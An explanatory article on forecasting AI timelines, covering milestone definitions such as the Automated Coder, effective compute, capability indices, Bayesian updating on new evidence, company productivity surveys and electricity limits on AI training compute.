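# Indicators for updating AI timelines: electric power, new architectures and agentic coding

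## What AI timelines are and what they depend on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or doing any office job as well as a leading expert. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution over dates, including some chance that AI reaches that level much later or never, and revise it as evidence comes in. This evidence includes the supply of electricity, the design of AI models and the skill of AI agents at programming. Each relates to a different point in the chain of causes that runs from power stations through computer chips to the research that produces the next model.

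### Medians, likeliest years and early dates

Almost everyone summarizes a timeline with a single date instead of quoting the whole distribution. That date may be the median (when the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived), the mode (the single most likely year), or the date by which the chance reaches 10%. The median and the mode differ because timelines are heavily skewed. The milestone cannot arrive before today but might take fifty years, so the curve peaks early and then trails off. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, told a reader of its blog that slow scenarios also spread over more years than fast ones, because growth in computing and staff slows further into the future. A forecaster can therefore believe that 2028 is the most likely year and also that the milestone will probably come after 2028.

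Some news reports have compared forecast dates that measure different things. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027, the year the group thought most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Early in 2026, several newspapers compared the 2027 date with the output of the group's new model and reported a postponement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the old figure was a mode, while the new one came from running the model once with every input at its median value, which need not give the median of many runs. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but from 2028 to the end of 2030.

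Some published dates come with no clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noted that some statements by the AI company Anthropic ("we expect") sounded like a probability above 50%, while others did not.

The 10% date matters to anyone who has to be ready in time. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the full automation of coding at an AI company (they have since moved towards earlier dates):

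| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three give almost the same date for how soon a country should be prepared, but their dates for when the milestone will almost certainly have passed are forty years apart.

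### Which milestone

The most familiar target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything. Definitions vary so much that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the term only as a loose name for a group of milestones, which it defines separately.

The earliest of them is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The exact definition uses a thought experiment in which a present-day company has no human coders and the AI can use 5% of the company's computing. The AI is an AC if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. People could still be better at some coding tasks, because the test compares overall speed. The 5% limit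 excludes systems that would need an impractical amount of computing to do the job.

Besides writing code, research requires choosing a direction, picking experiments and interpreting the results, a skill these forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AC that, using 1% of the company's computing power, also matches the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the best researcher. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

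Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. In the working definition, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

The same person, looking at the same evidence, will give different dates for different milestones. In spring 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gave a 30% chance of "parity" in AI research by the end of 2028. Parity means that a company would do better to fire every human working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt gave about 26% for full automation, where firing them all would slow the work by only about 5%. Differences in wording can change the dates much more. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI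 Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year difference must come from how respondents interpreted the questions.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's does not reliably give the median time between them. Suppose a first milestone takes one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%, and the step from there to a second milestone has the same odds, independently. Each step has a median of one year. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36%, so the median time to the second milestone is eleven years. Subtracting the medians gives ten years for the second step, even though its median is one. Greenblatt's forecasts show a smaller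 discrepancy of this kind. The medians for research parity and TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, while the median wait between them, if parity came before 2035, was around 1.75 years.

Two people who use the same definitions and expect identical scores on every future test might still give different dates, because one of them thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how well AI can do real work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for much longer timelines.

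### From electricity to research, and back to algorithms

The chips in a data centre perform a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per unit of energy, so a company's supply of compute depends on how much electric power it can get and how efficient its chips are. The company uses that compute to train new models, test ideas in smaller experiments, and run finished models for customers and staff.

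Algorithms, including the architecture (the basic layout of the neural network), determine how capable a model becomes with a given amount of training. Since 2017 most large language models have used the transformer, an architecture that compares all pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. More capable models write more of the code, so researchers can start their experiments sooner. If the models also develop research taste, the ability to choose better experiments, the algorithms improve even faster.

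At that point the chain loops back only to the algorithms. The AI Futures Project left the automation of chip design and production out of its 2025 model. Lifland noted that these have longer lead times than software but might make a substantial difference within a year.

Forecasters combine the contributions of chips and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

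The gain is measured from a reference date. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in the reference year. A year later it uses 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with methods that need only a third as much compute for the same ability. Effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times as high, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is how much the company would have needed to reach the same ability with the old methods. If a power shortage had kept training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, effective compute would still have tripled. A new architecture contributes to the second factor through its compute multiplier, which is the compute the old methods need divided by the compute the new architecture needs for the same ability.

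The two factors depend on each other more than multiplying them implies. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips and power, so an electricity shortage would both shrink training runs and slow the search for algorithms that could compensate. In 2025 the AI Futures Project added experiment compute to its model, which had previously counted only labour. That change alone moved the model's forecast for the automation of coding about a year later.

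Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast AI research taste improves compared with how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. If the factor by which AI speeds up research first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months, the third takes under six, and the whole infinite series takes 40 months, though some physical limit would intervene first. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, the model gave a ratio of 1.2, counting only improvements in taste and no growth in compute. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Small changes in this ratio, which nobody had measured well, could therefore make the difference between gradual and explosive progress.

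### A scale for ability

The definition of effective compute refers to "the same ability", which has to be measured somehow. A single benchmark, or standard test, is a poor measure because weak models all score near zero on it and, a few years later, strong models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of such overlaps connects models that never took the same test.

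The statistics come from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and fits all of them at once to the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 it should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so a large rise in ARC-AGI score may reflect a fairly modest gain in ability. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

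There is decent evidence that the benchmarks measure a single ability. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, so models that do well at one kind of task mostly do well at others. The evidence that the scale's intervals are meaningful is weaker. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the modelling assumptions dictate the intervals. This matters for timelines because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. An apparent acceleration could be real or an artefact of the tests.

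Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with few links to the public data. Neither its scores nor changes in them are therefore directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Forecasts with and without a deliberate slowdown

A conditional forecast gives a date on the assumption that no government or company chooses to hold AI back, while an unconditional forecast accounts for the chance that one does. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made explicit that their dates were conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already assumed this, but their supplementary material had implied the opposite. Greenblatt's spring forecasts were a hybrid that included ordinary regulatory obstacles but "probably" mostly excluded aggressive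 policy responses.

The difference can be large enough to look like a disagreement. A forecaster might give a SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, put the chance of a serious slowdown at 30%, and think a SAR would then have only a 10% chance of arriving by that date. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the forecaster can truthfully call a SAR by the end of 2027 likely if nobody slows down and unlikely overall. A treaty to pause large training runs would lower only the overall probability, whereas a shortage of generating capacity would lower both, because it limits what is technically feasible.

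Published forecasts varied widely by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered a SAR likely in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of this somewhat under 50%. Erdil had earlier given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

Forecasters can also make a forecast conditional on a technical event, which helps show which step in the chain they disagree about. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely the growth of effective compute was to accelerate threefold (METR, 2025). It asked for an unconditional probability, and then for the probability if AI had acquired particular research skills. The experts thought a threefold acceleration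 would be more likely than not if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical even under that condition, so they doubted both that research would be automated and that automating it would lead to faster progress.

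## How far one observation should move a forecast

An observation should move a forecast further when it is much more likely under some possible futures than under others. A record test score should move the forecast little if people who expected slow progress and people who expected fast progress both predicted it. A year in which nothing dramatic happens can justify a large change if such a year would have been unlikely under fast progress.

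### Bayes' rule in odds form

For two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule is

odds of A to B afterwards = odds of A to B beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. Someone who starts at odds of 1:4 on A and sees something three times as likely under A should move to 3:4, or from 20% to 43%. Someone who starts at 1:99 should move only to 3:99, or from 1% to about 3%, so the two can agree on the likelihood ratio and still make different forecasts.

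An invented example uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that horizons double every 7 months, 50% that they double every 4 months and 20% that they double every 2 months. Four months after its last model, a company releases one with three times the horizon. Tripling amounts to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings, whereas the hypotheses predicted 0.57, 1 and 2. The measurement is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the relative likelihood of the result under each hypothesis is

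e^(−(1.58 − predicted doublings)² / (2 × 0.6²))

Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability, and dividing by the total so that they add up to 100%, gives the new probabilities:

| Doubling time | Before | Relative likelihood | After one result | After a second, independent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 0.24 | 13% | 5% |
| 4 months | 50% | 0.62 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 months | 20% | 0.79 | 29% | 37% |

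The model improved by over half a doubling more than the 4-month hypothesis predicted, but the result still made that hypothesis more likely because it counted heavily against the 7-month hypothesis. It hardly distinguished between the 4-month hypothesis and the fastest one, since the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.27. Even after two such results, the probability of the fastest hypothesis is still below 50%.

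The second result has to be independent, such as one from a pair of models from another company. The same company's next model is not fully independent, because if the first reading was too high by chance, the growth measured from it will be too low. A second test of the same model adds much less. Suppose the total noise of 0.6 combines 0.5 from the model, which happened to be unusually good for its date, and 0.33 from the test (the squares add up to roughly 0.6²). If a second test also shows a tripling, the probabilities become 11%, 58% and 31%. An unlimited number of such tests would move them only to 9%, 58% and 33%, because retesting the same model doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the model itself.

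### Expected news and missing news

If every hypothesis had given the result the same probability, the forecast would not have changed. Most headlines about new models report results that every hypothesis makes almost equally likely. For example, the chance that the new model would beat the old one was 83% under the slowest hypothesis and nearly 100% under the fastest, so a forecaster who learned only that it had done so should raise the probability of the fastest from 20% to less than 22%. An exact doubling would have seemed unremarkable, but it would have cut that probability to 6%.

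At the start of 2025, there seemed to be decent arguments for very fast AI progress, which might have meant time horizons of 8 hours by August. By then horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210, but they had not jumped to 8 hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt therefore cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of about one half. The chance for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because a year of steady progress also made the trend look more trustworthy.

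Missing evidence counts only if it should have appeared by now. If a fast scenario gave a 60% chance of some event by August and a slow one gave 10%, the event's absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If the fast scenario gave only 15%, the ratio is 0.94 and the absence should barely move the forecast.

A forecaster's probability today must also equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If it doesn't, the forecaster can already predict some of the future evidence and should account for it now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2023 that nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The probability can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. A forecaster at 20% may see a 90% chance of falling to 17% and a 10%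 chance of rising to 47%, which averages out at 20%. So a steady shift of published dates in one direction doesn't by itself prove that the forecasters are reasoning badly.

This rule is hard to apply. Carlsmith saw a demonstration of 25 AI characters living in a small simulated town and felt drawn to the idea that our own world is a simulation, even though he had been nearly certain that such demonstrations would come. By the same reasoning, people who expect AI to improve a great deal, and expect to be alarmed when it does, should be alarmed already.

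### Levels, slopes and changes of slope

Suppose a milestone is seven doublings away at four months each, or 28 months. If today's models turn out to be twice as good as everyone thought, only six doublings remain and the date comes forward by four months. If doublings turn out to take three months, it comes forward by seven months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it also comes forward by about seven months. For a milestone fourteen doublings away, better current models still bring the date forward by only four months, but three-month doublings bring it forward by 14 months and shrinking doubling times by about 25.

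The signals that matter most for distant milestones, a trend's slope and changes in that slope, are the hardest to measure. Estimating a level takes one measurement, a slope at least two, and a change of slope at least three. If the measurements are equally spaced and their errors are independent and equal in size, the error in the slope is about 1.4 times that of one measurement, and the error in the change of slope is about 2.4 times.

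In August 2025, Greenblatt could not tell whether the year's faster doubling was the start of a steeper trend or a one-time jump followed by a return to the old trend. The jump would have come with OpenAI's release of o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. More data has since made a steeper trend more plausible. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index climbed at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although some other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration.

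Repeated surprises can justify a larger update than a single one. Around the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. In a spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave this little weight by itself, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations that already accounted for Opus 4.5. Greenblatt had also seen AIs do software projects that would take people months, though their taste and judgement were improving more slowly. Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

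That is a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, described the same few months as a magnitude-9 earthquake for the profession. Both reactions can be reasonable, because a large change in how people write software today need only roughly double the odds of a further milestone in 2028, particularly for someone who already thought the change fairly likely.

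### Signals with a common cause

In early 2025 the heads of three AI companies all sounded confident about AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company knew how to build it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" in two or three years. The careers organization 80,000 Hours connects their confidence to the new reasoning models, which had impressed people both inside and outside the companies. A forecaster who had already revised a timeline because of those models' test results should have moved it very little in response to the three statements, since they mostly reflected the same evidence.

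Agreement between forecasting methods strengthens a signal somewhat, but it raises the same difficulty, because the methods are less independent than they look. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing trends have all shifted towards earlier dates, and argue that consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. But the experts and the traders had been using the same chatbots and could read one another's forecasts.

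A better model will raise an AI company's code output, its staff's estimates of their own productivity and its revenue, all within a few months. Counting these as three separate confirmations would be a mistake, because they share a cause. They can still partly check each other. If staff reported huge gains but customers bought nothing, a forecaster would have reason to doubt the staff.

### Newman's list of January 2025

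Weighing evidence honestly is easier for forecasters who have written down beforehand what would count. In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) set out the slowest and fastest scenarios that seemed defensible and looked for observable differences between them. Newman used AGI to mean AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

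In the slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving, but only at well-defined problems with right and wrong answers. These make up only part of most jobs, which limits the gain. If AI makes someone ten times faster at half the work, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even if that half took no time at all, the job would go only twice as fast. Agents mostly disappoint, AI research goes at most twice as fast, and by 2035 AI has changed the world about as much as smartphones did.

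The fast scenario relies on synthetic data, or machine-generated training material. Computing power can then substitute for both human-written text and human researchers, so AI increasingly drives its own improvement. This scenario still requires several breakthroughs, including continuous learning (getting better at a job while doing it), and Newman struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

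Newman thought the most telling sign would be how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. The version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, lists public signs instead. In the fast scenario, it says, there should be major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Most of the readings below come from Wiblin, who recorded them in July 2026, but Greenblatt made the remark about GPT-5, for Redwood Research.

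| Sign of the fast scenario | Reading by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, on real problems as well as tests | An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry |
| Agents come into wide use | They took off among programmers in December 2025 and then reached millions of other people |
| People hand AI long tasks | Programmers showed off games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours |
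| AI copes with messy work outside a chat window | AI managers still struggled to run a real shop and café |
| A larger model makes a broad leap, preferably in 2025 | No very large jump up to and including GPT-5; a jump with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Perhaps $600 billion in 2026, with the world's AI computing tripling each year |
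| At least one new technique a year as important as reasoning models | None that Wiblin could identify, and no visible progress on continual learning |

The slow scenario has done badly. It had pundits still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well past 2030, but agents became useful within a year of its publication. Newman deliberately chose two extremes, though, so most of the probability the slow scenario lost should go to the wide range between them, much as the 4-month hypothesis gained in the worked example. Several rows in the table also share a cause. Wide use, long tasks and some of the spending all followed once models could complete many steps without going wrong.

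The last row is the most instructive because Newman expected useful agents to depend on new techniques, and they came without any. Wiblin's explanation is that more data and computing lowered the chance of a mistake at each step until long chains of steps began to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps in a row, and at 99.9% the chance rises to 90%. Newman had noted in a footnote that gradual improvement might cross a threshold nobody could see in advance. Even so, a forecaster watching mainly for continual learning would have believed in the slow scenario throughout December 2025. It seems safer to watch for results than for the method expected to produce them. The lack of breakthroughs still matters, because Newman thought AGI would need them, and AGI is a much higher bar than useful agents.

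### What makes an indicator worth watching

Discrimination between scenarios comes first, and the likelihood ratio measures it, but only for an event that has already happened. An indicator that would be decisive and will almost certainly never occur is not much use to someone choosing what to watch. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the value of information instead, which is the uncertainty about the main question now minus the average uncertainty that will remain once the indicator has turned out one way or the other:

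value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the outcome and q is the chance that the indicator occurs. The outcome's probability becomes p₁ if the indicator occurs and p₀ if it doesn't. The entropy H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) measures uncertainty, from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for an even chance.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance. One indicator has a 1% chance of occurring and would raise the forecast to 90%, a likelihood ratio of 36. Another has a 40% chance of occurring and would raise the forecast to 35%, a likelihood ratio of 2.2, but its absence would lower the forecast to 10%. The first indicator provides 0.017 bits of expected information and the second provides 0.067, about four times as much.

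Choosing such indicators is difficult, because a list can sound sensible and contain little information. Dai and colleagues gave eight AI models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for smaller questions whose answers would help to settle them. They checked how far the market price moved when each answer came in. Even the three best models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did only slightly better than a baseline that used random timing, and the other five were indistinguishable from it.

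An indicator also needs lead time. Sarma and colleagues suggest planners should drop their assumption of a long timeline if AI automates more than half of AI research. That would certainly distinguish short timelines from long ones, but the change planners want warning of would already be well under way. Spending on data centres gives earlier notice, though it reflects investors' beliefs as much as AI's abilities. Planners also need to check indicators often. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

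Their other example of a trigger, AI that can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, is hard to measure. By March 2026, the month before the report came out, Greenblatt had already watched AIs do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on software projects whose results were easy to check. The code was poor, and Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to prod the AIs to continue. Whether this met the condition depends on the kind of project, how often the AI must succeed and how much help it may have, none of which the trigger specifies.

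AI researchers nevertheless tend to watch coding. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports 22 interviews that covered what evidence would considerably change the researchers' minds. Coding ability came up eight times and a large gain in researchers' productivity three times. Two researchers mentioned AI companies deciding to keep their best models to themselves. After such a decision, a lack of impressive new releases would no longer be evidence of slow progress.

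How well an indicator resists gaming depends mostly on what companies are trying to improve. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions leak into training data, both of which can happen without dishonesty. Companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, because it sells and because automatic checks make it easy to train. A rise in coding scores is therefore weaker evidence about AI in general than it would be if companies hadn't targeted coding. Private tests and monthly new questions prevent leaks, but they can't correct for this targeting.

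### Statements and surveys from AI companies

A company's statement is evidence to the extent that the company would have said something else if the facts were different. The company's interests make the statement weaker evidence, but not worthless, and it isn't always obvious which way they bias it. A company raising money has a reason to make its AI sound powerful. But the same company may have promised to take extra precautions once AI speeds up research enough, which gives it a reason to conclude that AI hasn't done so yet.

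Anthropic's staff surveys are a good test of how far one observation should move a forecast. In February 2026, its researchers' median estimate of their productivity gain from Opus 4.6 was 2x, and the average estimate for Mythos was 4x. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd is sceptical that the gains are this large because the survey was informal, the heaviest users of AI were more likely to answer, and METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated the gain from Mythos at about 1.55x.

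If staff would need to work four times as fast to make up for losing AI, Greenblatt's median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away, almost entirely because AI would be further along than it had seemed, not because it would be improving faster from the same point. But the respondents may have meant only that their present tasks would take four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

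Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance that the true figure is 4 and a 95% chance that it is near 1.5. If staff had an 80% chance of reporting 4 in the first case and a 30% chance in the second, the survey would raise the 5% to about 12%. That change is meaningful but far too small to justify adopting the 1.3 years.

The trend in the answers may be more reliable than their level. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, a rise from 2 to 4 means the true gain also doubled. This comparison works only if similar people answer the same question each time, and Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. Greenblatt asked the company to release the survey's wording, say how long people spent answering, and explain its own view, even if it had to redact some of the evidence. Better still, an outside organization could interview the staff.

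Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Readers can take this caveat nearly at face value.

Dated predictions are also useful because they can eventually be checked. Anthropic has officially forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave this about a 6% chance but thought the company deserved some credit for making a prediction at all. If the date passes without such a system, someone who agreed with Greenblatt will have learned very little about AI, but somewhat more about how much weight to give Anthropic's next forecast.

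## Electric power as a limit on AI computing

AI timelines depend on computing, which depends on electricity. Power plants and grid connections take years to arrange, so forecasters can predict some of the limits on computing in advance. Much of the equipment that will power AI in 2029 is already on order.

### From power to training compute

The relationship is

training compute = power × operations per joule × utilization × time

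A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying power by time gives energy, and multiplying energy by the number of operations per joule gives the number of operations. Utilization is the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of top speed because they spend much of a training run waiting for data.

Take a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of around a million American homes. It trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. That makes 7.1 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At 40% utilization the site performs

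10⁹ × 7.1 × 10¹¹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 25 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives for a recent frontier training run.

Nvidia's newer GB200, the chip at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and has a rated power of 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building, which gives 3 kilowatts per chip and 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the same 100 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, 0.3 GW was running at Abilene in April 2026, and Epoch AI put the site's computing power that spring at the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. These site figures give 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the same as the estimate from the chip's rated power.

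The improvement looks small because the first calculation allowed less power for overheads. With the same factor of 2.5, an H100 needs 1.75 kilowatts and the site can perform only 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the newer chip gives about 45% more. Anyone converting gigawatts into FLOP should check whether the power figure refers to the chips, the servers or the whole site, because this can change the result almost as much as a new generation of chips.

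In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split about equally among training, experiments and serving models to users. A company short of power can therefore protect its largest training run for a while by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

The largest training runs may also need more power than any single plant can supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading system in 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. The largest power plant in the United States generates about 7 GW. Ostrovsky doubts that this will stop companies, because they can spread a run over several sites linked by fibre-optic cable. The total power available across a country matters more than the output of any one plant.

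### How much power, and how soon

*Key questions on energy and AI* (International Energy Agency [IEA], 2026) reports that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024, and consumption at data centres built for AI rose by about 50%. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

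Supplying that growth is slow. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. In many places a new grid connection takes five to ten years, and some sites also have to wait for new transmission lines. By contrast, Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. A company that orders a turbine in December 2026 should expect it around the end of 2031, so gas plants that open in 2028 will mostly use turbines ordered years ago. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and S&P Global described them as the highest since 2000.

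Despite the boom, the IEA's central forecast for 2030 has hardly changed since its 2025 report. It still expects data centres to use about 950 TWh, with consumption at AI sites tripling. The forecast is based on the number of servers that factories can ship, and in late 2025 they ran short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Analysts think memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the IEA had already assumed. So far, parts shortages have held up the extra investment. The IEA sees more uncertainty after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

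The research firm BloombergNEF has revised its forecasts much more. In July 2026 it forecast 194 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States by 2035, up from 106 GW seven months earlier. The 106 GW forecast was already 36% above the one from April 2025 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to developers announcing another 101 GW of projects.

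Announcements are weak evidence, because companies can make them without spending much. Companies that have never built a data centre own 52 of the 100 largest American projects. In Texas, the queue of large customers asking for a grid connection, most of them data centres, grew from 63 GW to over 230 GW in 13 months, although the whole state has never used more than 85 GW at once. Finished buildings are better evidence, and they also indicate growth. Utility Dive reported that American data centres had reached 47 GW by the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had predicted.

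The two organizations' forecasts for 2030 are hard to reconcile. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh for the whole world equals an average of 108 GW, while BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of capacity in the United States alone. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, but if American sites averaged 60%, they would use about 620 TWh in 2030. That is 65% of the IEA's world total, compared with about half in 2025 on the same assumption. Either the American share will grow considerably or at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

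The insurance broker Howden calculated that power to American data centres had grown 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity only 2%, according to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) in Fortune. This comparison, which circulated in November 2026, makes the problem sound worse than it is, because data centres started small. In 2025 they took only about 5% of grid capacity, so 19% growth requires new capacity equal to about 1% of the grid, or half of what the grid adds in a year. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's growth by about 2030.

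### Local opposition and private gas plants

Local politics has become an obstacle too. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Electricity bills are part of the reason. Cornell University researchers estimated that data centres in the four grids they studied paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs connected with their growth in 2025.

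It is hard to say how much computing this opposition will prevent. Measures probably reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, and a developer who loses in one county can try another, though moving takes time. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that 50% to 60% of projects will probably miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers are counting on.

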